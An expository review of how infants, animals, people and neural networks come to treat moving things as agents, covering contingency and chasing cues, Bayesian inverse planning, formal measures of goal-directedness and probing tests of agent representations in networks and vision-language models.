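A small calculation makes it clearer what the variable exchange has that the others lack. Suppose that A plays a high or a low tone, each half the time and in no particular order, and B then plays one of the same two tones. Before B plays, a listener who has not heard A faces one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that hearing A removes:

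mutual information = uncertainty about B − uncertainty about B after hearing A

If B matches A three times in four, the uncertainty left after hearing A is

−(0.75 × log₂ 0.75) − (0.25 × log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits

so the mutual information is about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. The remaining 0.81 bits are new information, meaning what B's tone tells a listener who has already heard A's.

| How B chooses its tone | Mutual information | New information from B |
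|---|---|---|
| Always copies A | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Matches A three times in four | about 0.19 bits | about 0.81 bits |
| Ignores A | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The proposed cue to agency is a response that depends on the signal before it but isn't fully predictable from it. An echo is fully predictable, while two radios on different stations are independent of each other. The dependence and the unpredictability must both be above zero, but the experiments provide no evidence that three matches in four is a special value.

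Mutual information only illustrates the cue here, and there is no evidence that babies compute it. It can't distinguish matching from opposing, since it would still be 1 bit if B always played the opposite tone from A. It is also the same in both directions, so you need the order of events to tell who is responding to whom.

The calculation also shows a gap in the tone experiments. In the table, B copies an A that keeps changing. In the experiments' identical condition, A played the same three sounds throughout each video, so there was no variation in A for B's choice to depend on until the next video, which used a new set. Babies may have lost interest because B copied A exactly or because the sounds didn't change within a video. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need an A that varies from turn to turn and a B that copies it exactly.

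The idea that a good but imperfect match is a sign of another agent predates these experiments. Watson proposed that babies from about four months prefer high but imperfect contingency, which would draw them towards other people. A baby's own body gives perfect contingency, since the leg it sees moves exactly when it feels the leg move. In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) showed five-month-olds live video of their own legs alongside video that did not match their movements. The babies looked more at the mismatched video, so they could detect perfect contingency and did not prefer it. The experiment can't show whether they prefer high but imperfect contingency, because it compared only a perfect match with no match.

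An "imperfect" reply can be unpredictable in whether it comes, when it comes or what it consists of. In the tone experiments every reply came on time, so only the content varied. An experiment with dogs suggests, by contrast, that predictable timing can be a cue to agency. Dogs treated an object as an agent only if it reacted to every one of a person's commands after a short and nearly constant delay, according to the review in Lemaire, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2022), *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion*.

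### Unpredictable timing in newly hatched chicks

Lemaire and colleagues tested whether animals without visual experience are sensitive to contingency between moving objects. They gave each newly hatched chick a choice between two screens for six minutes. One screen showed a display that resembled a hen with her brood. Three small red discs moved about while a larger disc stayed still. A quarter of a second after the larger disc moved off, the small ones began to converge on it. On the other screen, the discs covered the same distances at the same speeds, but in random directions and in random order.

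The researchers expected the chicks to choose the family. Most did the opposite, and five more experiments, each with 46 new chicks, looked for the reason:

- **Original films:** 35 chicks first approached the random film and 11 the family.
- **Large disc only:** 22 approached the disc from the random film and 24 the other.
- **Small discs only:** the chicks split 23 to 23.
- **Small discs as outlines:** 31 approached the random film and 15 the family. The outlines made the gathering look less like a single object looming towards the chick, so fear of looming objects probably doesn't explain the preference.
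- **Same timing, different directions:** 28 approached a film in which the small discs kept their timing but no longer converged, and 18 approached the family. The difference was not significant.
- **Different timing, neither converging:** 30 approached the random film and 16 the one with regular timing.

The preference appeared only when both kinds of disc were present and their timing differed between the films. Lemaire and colleagues conclude that chicks prefer moving objects whose timing can't be predicted from one another. The chicks must have been comparing the discs in some way, because the large disc's irregular timing produced no preference when it was alone.

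Lemaire and colleagues suggest that the family may have been too regular to look alive, since the small discs always followed after the same delay. This would make the chicks' response consistent with that of the babies in the tone experiments. But the film the chicks preferred had no dependable timing between the discs, so it corresponds to the bottom row of the table, not the middle one. A film in which the small discs usually followed the large one, after varying delays, would test the suggestion better. Alternatively, the chicks may have understood the family quickly and gone to investigate the more unusual film.

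Other research on birds suggests a larger role for contingency. Lemaire and colleagues describe experiments in which quail chicks imprinted more strongly on an object if its movements depended on their own behaviour. For chicks, as for babies, taking part in an exchange may have different effects from watching one.

### Chasing

In a chase, the chaser's movement is contingent on the target's and also directed toward it. The chaser has to keep changing course as its target moves, and the target often changes course in response. Lemaire and Vallortigara single out chasing as a display that makes simple shapes look strongly alive.

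A chaser's movements have to depend on its target's movements without copying them. Tauzin and Gergely point out that a predator mirroring every movement of its prey would never get any closer, and one moving at random would get closer only by luck.

Responses to others can also be somewhat inaccurate. In 2009, Gao, Newman and Scholl measured how far a chaser can stray before adults miss the chase. Adults watched moving discs, one of which, the wolf, might be chasing another, the sheep. The wolf headed in a random direction within a set angle on either side of the sheep. Adults spotted the chase easily when that angle was small, but detection fell off once the wolf could stray by much more than about 30 degrees.

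A wolf that strays further from a direct path to the sheep is still a threat. If its heading can differ from the direct path by up to θ radians either way, and all headings within that limit are equally likely, the average share of its movement that carries it towards the sheep is sin θ / θ. This share is about 95% when the limit is 30 degrees, 83% at 60 and 64% at 90. People can therefore miss a pursuit that is working quite well, because the wolf's movement still depends on where the sheep is but no longer looks like chasing.

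Even a direct chase takes effort to find among other objects. According to *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each extra object slowed people's search for a chase about twice as much as their search for objects of the same colour. Ji, Ward and Green (2023), in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, point out that experiments on chasing often use a simple "heat-seeking" wolf (the chasing object). The results of those experiments may not apply to more complicated kinds of pursuit.

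Lemaire and colleagues report in their review that three-month-olds distinguish chasing from random movement and look more at the chase. However, one study they cite suggests that this depends more on how often the shapes change speed than on how they move in relation to each other. Three-month-olds could therefore prefer the chase without noticing that one shape is chasing another.

By five months, the preference can reverse. *Perception of animate motion in dogs* describes experiments that showed a chase on one side of a screen and shapes moving independently on the other. Five-month-olds, adults and dogs all shifted their attention to the independent shapes. The usual explanation is that they quickly recognised the chase and then turned to the side they had not yet understood. This may be right, but it makes looking hard to use as evidence, since a preference for either side would count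 as recognising the chase. The dog results are also inconsistent. Dogs shifted their attention in the first of these studies, *Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs*, which used dots, and again with triangles, but a later study of two breeds found no clear difference.

Monkeys can learn to pick out a chase for a reward, so researchers can test them without having to interpret where they look. Atsumi, Koda and Masataka (2017), in *Goal attribution to inanimate moving objects by Japanese macaques*, trained two macaques to tell chasing from random movement, then tested which features they used. The monkeys did not reliably choose pairs of shapes with highly correlated paths, so correlation was not their cue. They could also tell a chase from a control film in which the distance between the two shapes matched the chase at every moment, so they were not relying on distance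 either.

Atsumi and colleagues interpret this as goal attribution, but a monkey could succeed just by learning that one shape keeps heading towards the other. In contrast, the twelve-month-olds who expected a chasing ball to use a newly widened gap had to predict a route the ball had never taken.

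## Weighing an agent against other explanations of the same data

The cues to agency could work in two ways. The brain might contain detectors, each of which responds to one feature, such as a sudden change of speed, and makes the animal treat the moving thing as an agent whatever else is happening. Alternatively, a learner might compare possible explanations of a movement and settle on "agent" when that explanation predicts the movement better than the others. On this inference account, a cue matters only because other explanations have trouble with it, and each cue leaves at least one of them open:

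| Cue | Explanation it counts against | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-propulsion | Something pushed the object | It is a clockwork toy |
| Efficiency | It moves at random | It runs on rails along the shortest route |
| Choice between targets | It had only one place to go | Its rails lead past one target to the other |
| Path variation | It follows a fixed route | It is a marble that always settles at the bottom of a bowl |
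| Contingency | The two things move independently | A wire connects them |

### Detectors or inference

The detector account is strongest for newly hatched chicks, which prefer objects that rise or change speed before they have seen anything else move. Detectors are also fast and don't require the animal to consider alternatives. Research on adults gives the account some support, since people can miss an effective chase if the chaser doesn't head almost straight for its target. A detector for direct approach would miss such a chase, though an observer who weighed the whole path could notice it.

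The inference account best explains cases where the same movement leads to different expectations. Babies treat a jump differently depending on whether a wall was in the way, so a detector for jumps alone can't explain their expectations. A detector for jumps over obstacles could account for this, but babies also infer walls they can't see and expect a chaser to use a newly widened gap. Each new situation seems to need another detector, whereas a learner who compares explanations can use the same method every time.

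The two accounts make different predictions when the learner already has another good explanation for a cue. Suppose babies watch several objects drift from left to right across a table, as if a current were carrying them. A new object then starts moving from rest. A detector for self-propulsion should respond whichever way the object goes, but a learner who compares explanations should be readier to see a goal if the object moves against the current. Babies stop attributing a goal to a box when it has a long handle that someone could be holding, but a simple rule about handles would have the same effect. The current would be a better test because babies could not already have such a rule for it.

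Evolution could have equipped babies to compare explanations, and babies could learn a new detector, so whether a mechanism is built in doesn't depend on which one it is. The two mechanisms could also work together. Detectors would draw attention to something and make "agent" a more likely explanation from the start, and inference would then work out the goal. This combination fits the evidence better than either account alone, because most of the evidence for detectors concerns attraction and most of the evidence for inference concerns goals.

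### Inverse planning

Bayes' rule states the inference account exactly. For an agent with some goal g:

P(agent with goal g | movement) = P(movement | agent with goal g) × P(agent with goal g) / P(movement)

The numerator multiplies how well the explanation predicts the movement by how plausible the explanation was beforehand. The denominator adds up this product for every explanation, including those without an agent, so one explanation can become more probable only if others become less probable.

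To apply the rule, an observer needs to know how an agent with a given goal would probably move. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people work this out by imagining how they would plan a route to that goal. In their model, an action's value for a goal is higher the less the rest of the journey would cost, and its probability rises exponentially with that value:

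P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for the goal)

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. When β is zero, the agent moves at random, and when β is very high, it almost never makes a mistake. Suppose there are four possible moves, and each of the three wrong ones would make the journey two steps longer. If β is 1.65, the right move is exp(1.65 × 2) ≈ 27 times as likely as each wrong one, which gives it a probability of 27/30, or 0.9.

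Planning goes from a goal to actions, and the observer does inverse planning by inferring the goal from the actions. The observer can then predict the agent's next action by working out what the agent would do under each possible goal and weighting each prediction by how probable that goal is. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presented an early version of the model that could predict what an agent would do when the obstacles around it changed.

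In the first experiment of the 2009 paper, 16 people watched clips of a dot moving through simple mazes that contained three possible goals, marked A, B and C. Each of the 99 clips stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. In the first, the dot had a single fixed goal. In the second, the goal could change along the way, and in the third, the dot could make a stop on the way to its final goal. The fourth was a simple rule of thumb based only on the dot's most recent move.

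The model with changeable goals fitted best. One comparison clearly shows that people used more than the direction of movement to judge the dot's goal. The dot took the same path round a wall in two clips, but in one the wall had a gap that led more directly to B. Viewers of that clip thought B a much less likely goal early on, apparently because a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

The rule of thumb's poor fit shows that people remember earlier moves, but it doesn't rule out detectors in general. Baker and colleagues built the rule as a version of their own model in which the goal can change freely after every move, so it still takes walls into account. The experimenters had also told the viewers that the dots were intelligent aliens, so the experiment tested how people choose between goals after they have accepted that something is an agent. Deciding whether something is an agent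 requires considering explanations that don't involve an agent.

### Six moves on a grid

A small example shows how such a comparison works. An object on a grid can move in four directions, and at each step one of the four is the efficient move towards a red square. The object makes six efficient moves in a row. If it is an agent that wants to reach the red square and makes the efficient move with probability 0.9, the probability of this path is

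0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If it is a random walker, which chooses each direction equally often, the probability is

0.25⁶ ≈ 0.00024

The path is therefore about 2,200 times more probable under the agent explanation. This ratio overstates the evidence if the observer didn't know the goal beforehand. With ten equally likely goals, the red square gets a tenth of the initial probability, so the ratio falls to about 220, or slightly more if some of the other goals also fit the path.

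A likelihood ratio of 220 can still leave the observer doubtful. If only one object in a thousand in this setting is an agent, the probability that this one is an agent rises from 0.1% to about 18%. A face or fur could matter by raising the initial probability.

A third explanation is that the object runs on a fixed track. If the track follows the same route, and the object slips off as often as the agent makes a mistake, the object also makes the six moves with probability 0.53. The moves then fit both explanations equally well, and they still do however many times the observer watches the same path.

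Efficient movement is evidence against a track only to the extent that a track would be unlikely to follow the efficient route. If people laid tracks at random, only one in 4,096 six-move tracks would follow it. But people usually lay rails and pipes to get somewhere by a short route, so an efficient track may not be much of a coincidence. Repetition can even favour the track. A track that never slips would produce the same route every time, while the agent would repeat it with probability 0.53 each time, so nine perfect repeats would cancel odds of 220 to 1 in favour of the agent. The observer could keep the agent explanation by concluding that this agent hardly ever makes mistakes, but the repeats would still not favour an agent over a track.

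Now someone moves an obstacle, which changes the efficient move at two of the six steps. The object follows the new efficient route. An object on the old track would have to slip in exactly the right direction twice, with a probability of about 0.033 each time:

| What the object does | Agent | Fixed track | Random walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six efficient moves before the obstacle moves | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00024 |
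| Six efficient moves afterwards | 0.53 | 0.00073 | 0.00024 |

The object is equally efficient in both rows, but only the second row distinguishes an agent from an object on a track, by a ratio of 729 to 1. Changed circumstances therefore provide more evidence than efficiency alone. This is why experimenters remove walls and swap toys, and why varying a box's route helps learners represent it as an agent.

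### Physical systems that look goal-directed

Some things with no goals also respond to changed circumstances. A stone rolling downhill reaches the valley from many starting points and goes around boulders on the way. If we treat the stone as an agent that wants to be in the valley, we can predict this, but we would also predict that it will get over a small rise between it and the valley. In fact, it will stop in the hollow before the rise unless it has enough speed. The slope and the stone's speed explain both cases without a goal.

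Light is harder to dismiss because it passes a version of the barrier test. Fermat's principle says that light takes the quickest path between two points (strictly, a path whose travel time hardly changes if the path shifts slightly). Light moves more slowly in water than in air, so the quickest path bends at the surface and covers less distance in water than a straight line would, much as a lifeguard runs along the beach before starting to swim. A ray that meets water at 45 degrees from the perpendicular continues at about 32 degrees. If glass replaces the water, the angle becomes about 28 degrees, and the new path is again the quickest.

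Light fails the target-switch test. Fermat's principle gives its path between two points only if we specify both. If a torch beam hits a coin at the bottom of a pool and someone moves the coin, the beam does not follow it. The beam's angle and the speeds of light in air and water are enough to predict where it will go, without reference to a destination. Changing the obstacles is therefore not always enough to identify an agent, and it helps to move the target as well.

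A thermostat responds to changes that affect its target, such as an open window or a new setting. But if an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat alone, the thermostat will switch on the cooler when the room is too cold and keep it on. Describing the thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees therefore predicts its behaviour only while the device it switches on warms the room.

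A homing missile passes both tests more convincingly, because it turns when its target turns and can reach it from many directions. A decoy flare helps identify the goal. If the missile goes after the flare, it is following heat rather than the aircraft. A pilot who treats the missile as an agent will predict its movements well, and may have no time to predict them any other way. But the prediction fails if a ridge comes between the missile and the aircraft and the missile flies straight into it, because an agent trying to hit the aircraft would have gone round.

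Natural selection can also seem to pursue a goal. Dark peppered moths became common in English woods when soot blackened the trees, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Selection produced camouflage in both conditions, but it can't normally take a population through several generations of worse camouflage to reach a better design, just as a slowly rolling stone can't climb a rise to reach a lower valley. We can predict both the successes and the failures from the rule that moths which survive and breed more become more common.

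The stone, the missile and natural selection all have trouble reaching an end when they must first move away from it. A detour is therefore better evidence of a goal than a direct approach, although a simple device, such as a toy robot that turns whenever it meets a wall, can sometimes make a detour too.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of agents fits this way of weighing explanations. He distinguishes three stances for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses what it is made of and the laws of physics, and the design stance uses what its maker built it to do. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett argues that treating something as an agent is justified when this helps predict its behaviour.

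On this view, it makes sense for the pilot to treat the missile as an agent, whatever is inside it. Whether it makes sense can depend on the observer, since the missile's engineer may find the missile easier to predict from its circuits. The intentional stance doesn't specify how much better the predictions must be, or what to compare them with. Several researchers have tried to make this precise, but their definitions differ on whether thermostats and trained computer programs count as agents.

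### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system. A device description states how the system responds to its inputs, and an agent description states what it is trying to achieve. They give each kind an initial probability of one half and use Bayes' rule to see which better predicts what the system does.

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last one and what is in the square ahead, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. The odds below come from the likelihoods they report:

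| What the triangle does | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one, because it is longer and still contains many moves that a simple device would be unlikely to make. A route therefore doesn't have to be perfectly efficient to be evidence of an agent. The last row shows that the answer depends on which explanations the observer considers. An explanation in which all four moves are equally likely would have been favored over the device by about 20 to 1, but it was not included as a separate hypothesis. In another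 test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course to another. The agent explanation was favored only when it allowed the goal to change.

Outside a small grid, an observer could always invent a complicated device that fits the behaviour perfectly. As one remedy, Orseau and colleagues propose halving a description's initial probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. By this standard, a falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because the device description, "heat when it is cold", is about as short as the agent description, "keep the room at this temperature".

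They count the policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as inviting an agent description, even though it can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and could then look like an agent that wants to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues point out that the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. They define agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently.

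The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slides the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, a mouse that wants the cheese should learn to go left. They can also test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

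By this definition, the thermostat isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater cooled the room instead. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since they would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. A program that has finished learning by trial and error is usually not an agent either, but its training process is. AlphaGo's policy network, with its weights fixed, would generally fail this test. The missile would normally fail too, if reversing its fin controls made it steer away from the target. Natural selection arguably passes, since it would have favoured pale moths if dark wings had made moths easier to see.

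These results make more sense as an account of where a thermostat's or missile's apparent purpose came from than as a way to predict what a particular one will do. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Their definition also explains exactly why experiments that change circumstances are so informative. But a learner that only watches can't perform such experiments and has to rely on changes that happen to occur in its data.

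### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They find the value of β that makes a planner with a given goal predict the system best, and compare its predictions with random choice:

goal-directedness = average log-probability under the best-fitting planner − log-probability under random choice

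Suppose a mouse has two options and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The planner's average log-probability is −0.50 and random choice's is −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids it also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is goal-directed rather than random. Easier goals provide less evidence. In a grid with a cliff, an optimal player scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was any of three squares, because more ways of moving would have succeeded.

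MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the definition of Kenton and colleagues, although two people worked on both papers. To apply that definition, a modeller has to decide which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them, so the same mouse can count as an agent in one diagram and not in another. The score avoids this problem, but in the six-move example an object that always takes the only efficient path gets the maximum, 6 × ln 4 ≈ 8.3, whether it is an agent or runs on a fixed track. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score applies only to the circumstances in which it was measured, and suggest that changing those circumstances might separate true goals from false ones.

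The score also depends on what researchers choose to measure. If a system's goal can simply be to take the actions it takes, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score. A useful score therefore has to concern something beyond those actions, such as where the mouse ends up. A system that pursues something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score.

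In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo instead check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs and a goal. They don't ask whether this description predicts better than a physical one. The check requires access to the system's internal states, which an infant watching a box doesn't have.

### Whether there is a fact of the matter

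Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that scores like these measure only how well a formal model fits a system. They imagine a mouse beside a black hole. The mouse will fall in whichever way it moves, and whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller describes its options. They also point out that behaviour rarely settles exactly what a goal is. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger.

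When a person keeps reaching for the same toy in the same place, a baby can't tell from these reaches alone whether the goal is the toy or the place. More varied evidence can narrow down the possible goals, but it can't remove every ambiguity. A learner doesn't need to remove them all, because if two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation it will meet, it can predict that behaviour equally well with either.

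*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the more basic objection that using behaviour as the only test of agency equates behaving like an agent with being one, even though very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. This is a serious problem for establishing whether a system really has goals, but less of one for explaining why a learner represents something as an agent, because a learner that sees only behaviour can be right to choose the agent explanation and still be wrong about the underlying mechanism.

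## What would count as an agent representation in a neural network

An agent representation in a neural network is an internal state that stands for an agent and its goal and helps the network predict what the agent will do. Good predictions alone don't show that a network has one, because it might have memorised routes or found a shortcut. Researchers can only watch what a baby does, but they can record every number inside a network and change any of them, so they can ask for evidence beyond behaviour.

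### Four grades of evidence

Suppose a network watches films of a disc that moves among walls towards either a red square or a blue one, and learns to predict the disc's next position. Evidence that it represents the disc as an agent comes in four grades:

1. The network predicts the disc correctly in new circumstances, such as after the squares swap places or a wall disappears.
2. Researchers can read the disc's goal from the network's internal state before the disc arrives.
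3. When researchers change that state from "red" to "blue", the network predicts that the disc will turn towards the blue square.
4. The same state does the same job for other kinds of mover, such as a triangle that hops.

Grade 1 is the only one that experiments on babies can test. Grade 2 requires a probe, a small separate model that researchers train on the internal states of a finished network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results:

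score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Researchers collect the network's states from films whose goal they know, and adjust the weights w and the constant b until red goals give positive scores and blue goals negative ones. They then test the probe on new films. For example, if the weights are 1 and −1 and b is zero, the two-number state (2, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the probe classifies the goal as red.

A successful probe can mislead in several ways. A powerful probe might compute the goal itself from information about the disc's position, so researchers compare probes of different sizes. A probe can also rely on a coincidence in its training data. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control networks, gives the example of a probe that seems to read the target's position but has only learned to find the red mug, because the red mug was always the target during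 training. The study therefore calls decodability weak when a probe works on inputs like those it learned from, and strong when the same probe still works after researchers alter the inputs.

Even when information can be decoded accurately from a network, the network may not use it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes between information that is present in a network and information that plays a causal role in its predictions. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) adds that a language model's internal state might contain information about a story's future only because it helps to predict the current word.

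Grade 3 tests whether the state plays a causal role in the network's predictions. In the example with two numbers, subtracting 1 from the first and adding 1 to the second changes the state to (1, 2), which scores −1 and means blue. If the network now predicts that the disc will turn towards the blue square, it uses this state to predict the disc's movement. If the prediction stays the same or becomes nonsensical, the probe has probably found something else.

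Grade 4 is about generality. A network could have one state for where foxes are heading and another for where missiles are heading, with nothing in common between them. Removing the foxes from its training data would then leave the missile state unchanged.

All four grades require a comparison with movers that have no goals, much as Woodward compared a hand with a rod. Without it, what looks like a representation of a goal might only encode where any moving thing will end up, including a stone rolling downhill.

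### Pursuing goals and representing them

A network can behave like an agent without representing any other agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines networks that learned by trial and error to solve box-pushing puzzles. Probes can decode a network's plan for the boxes from its internal state, and changing that state makes the network take a different route. This is evidence of grades 2 and 3, but only for the network's own plan, because the puzzle contains no other agent whose goals it could represent.

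*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to read a language model's own next move from its internal state during a navigation task. After the model had reasoned about the task, a two-layer probe identified the move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A four-layer probe did worse, which suggests that the probes were not solving the navigation problem themselves. To count as an agent representation, the internal state would also have to track what some other mover was trying to do.

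*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite case, a program that observes shapes moving around a grid, infers which object each shape prefers, and rates how plausible the next movement is. The program represents agents explicitly but never pursues any of the objects itself.

The two are harder to separate in a network that learns to predict an agent's actions, because carrying out those predictions produces a system that behaves like the agent.

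### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

The first systematic attempts to give networks the infants' tests are now dated, but they show how a network can score highly without representing goals. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) contains thousands of short animations of simple shapes on a grid, seen from above. In each episode, a shape behaves consistently in eight films, and a ninth film shows either an expected or an unexpected outcome. The network's prediction error at the most surprising moment takes the place of an infant's looking time. A network gets a pair of outcomes right if its error is larger for the unexpected one, so guessing would score 50%.

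Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks on 28,000 simpler episodes. Two of the networks predicted the shape's next action, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. All three could learn from these episodes that shapes have lasting preferences and cannot pass through walls, but the tests combined these facts in new ways.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, then showed films from the benchmark to 11-month-olds over video calls. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the networks and the program of Tan and colleagues got right, and whether about 48 babies looked reliably longer at the unexpected outcome:

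| What the learner should expect | Three networks | Bayesian program | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows its target when the objects swap places | 26–48 | 99.7 | Yes |
| Another agent need not share its preference | 48–50 | 99.2 | No |
| It settles for the other object only if walls block its target | 74–82 | 99.7 | No |
| It takes an efficient path when the walls change | 93–99 | 94.9 | Yes |
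| It is less sure to be efficient if it has wasted effort before | 50–74 | 96.6 | No |
| It fetches a key only when it needs one | 67–80 | 98.5 | No |

The networks did very well on efficient paths but failed the target-switch test. In about 70% of the target-switch trials, two of them predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which it had chosen before. The network that scored 26% had learned the agent's usual location instead of its usual object. The high efficiency scores are weak evidence of goal attribution, because a network can predict short paths to the nearest object without tracking a particular agent's goal. At best, the networks reached grade 1, and only for efficiency.

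The babies passed only two of the six tests, so a system that solves the whole benchmark does more than the babies did with the same films. Stojnić and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures, for example that the babies couldn't tell what the key was for. They also measured how much each network's pattern of surprise differed from the babies'. The networks' discrepancies ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, while a hypothetical learner that was never surprised scored 0.143, a closer match than any of the networks. The comparison slightly disadvantages the networks, because the babies' reactions were weak and the measure penalises strong expectations even when they are correct.

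In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold matched the babies more closely with a video transformer, a newer type of network, but its errors were less encouraging than its scores.

The Bayesian program solved the benchmark by inverse planning, estimating each agent's preferences and how efficiently the agent moves. Its success is good evidence that eight films contain enough information for a learner that already assumes agents have goals. But Tan and colleagues wrote that assumption into the program and gave it the positions of the shapes directly, so it didn't have to interpret video. Reading or changing a goal inside the program is easy because the programmers put it there. We can learn little from this about whether a network would develop anything similar.

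### Learning the target-switch rule with and without a label

In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested how much advance information about which things are agents helps a network. They turned the target-switch test into sequences of pictures. Animate actors, such as girls and dogs, follow their old target to its new place, while inanimate ones, such as suitcases and flowers, go to the same place as before. The network has to predict whether the actor will go left or right, so chance is 50%.

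Two otherwise identical networks learned this task. One received a label with each actor, "animate" or "inanimate", but no information about what the labels meant. After training on 320 sequences, the network with labels reached perfect accuracy on new target objects. The network without labels reached about 80%, or 87% with four times as much data.

The gap was wider when the actors were also new. The network was shown how an actor behaved when one pair of objects swapped places, then had to predict what the same actor would do with another pair. The unlabelled network could have inferred the actor's type from the first swap, but it scored only 65%, while the labelled one again scored 100%.

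In another experiment, the input to both networks showed whether the actor had moved by itself, which in this artificial world was a perfect sign that it was animate. One network first learned to sort actors into animate and inanimate, then used the result for the main task, with nearly perfect accuracy. The other learned everything at once. Its accuracy rose from about 60% to 74% when Treger and Ullman doubled the data, and to 85% with their largest set. The pattern was the same in a last experiment, in which every actor was animate and had a favourite object. The network that received the favourite as a label was perfectly accurate, while the one that had to infer it reached about 82%.

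These results show how useful an agent category is for predicting the target-switch rule. They leave open whether networks can discover one, because the unlabelled network was still improving with more data. The labelled network's success with new actors doesn't count as grade 4, since Treger and Ullman labelled the new actors too. The unlabelled network partly reached grade 1. Probing its internal states for the difference between animate and inanimate actors might show whether it had found the category or memorised individual actors.

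### Vision-language models on the same test

Treger and Ullman also tested vision-language models, which are networks that take images or video together with text. They compared eight models with 200 people, each of whom watched one video. In half of the videos, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog walked to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum knocked something like a ball towards one of the two objects. After the objects swapped places, the viewer chose the more likely continuation.

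Treger and Ullman report how often each model chose correctly and conclude that most models did worse than people. Their figures are more revealing if we turn them into how often each model expected the actor to follow its old target. A viewer who distinguishes agents from other things should expect this much more often for animate actors, whatever its general preference for one answer:

| | Follows old target, animate (%) | Follows old target, inanimate (%) | Difference |
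|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 12 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 6 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 51 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 53 | −12 |

The more advanced model in each family clearly treated animate and inanimate actors differently, and the other four models did not. Claude Opus 4.6 looks poor on the animate videos alone, but it was six times as likely to expect a girl or a dog to follow the old target as it was to expect a ball to do so. Its weakness was a general preference for repeated paths.

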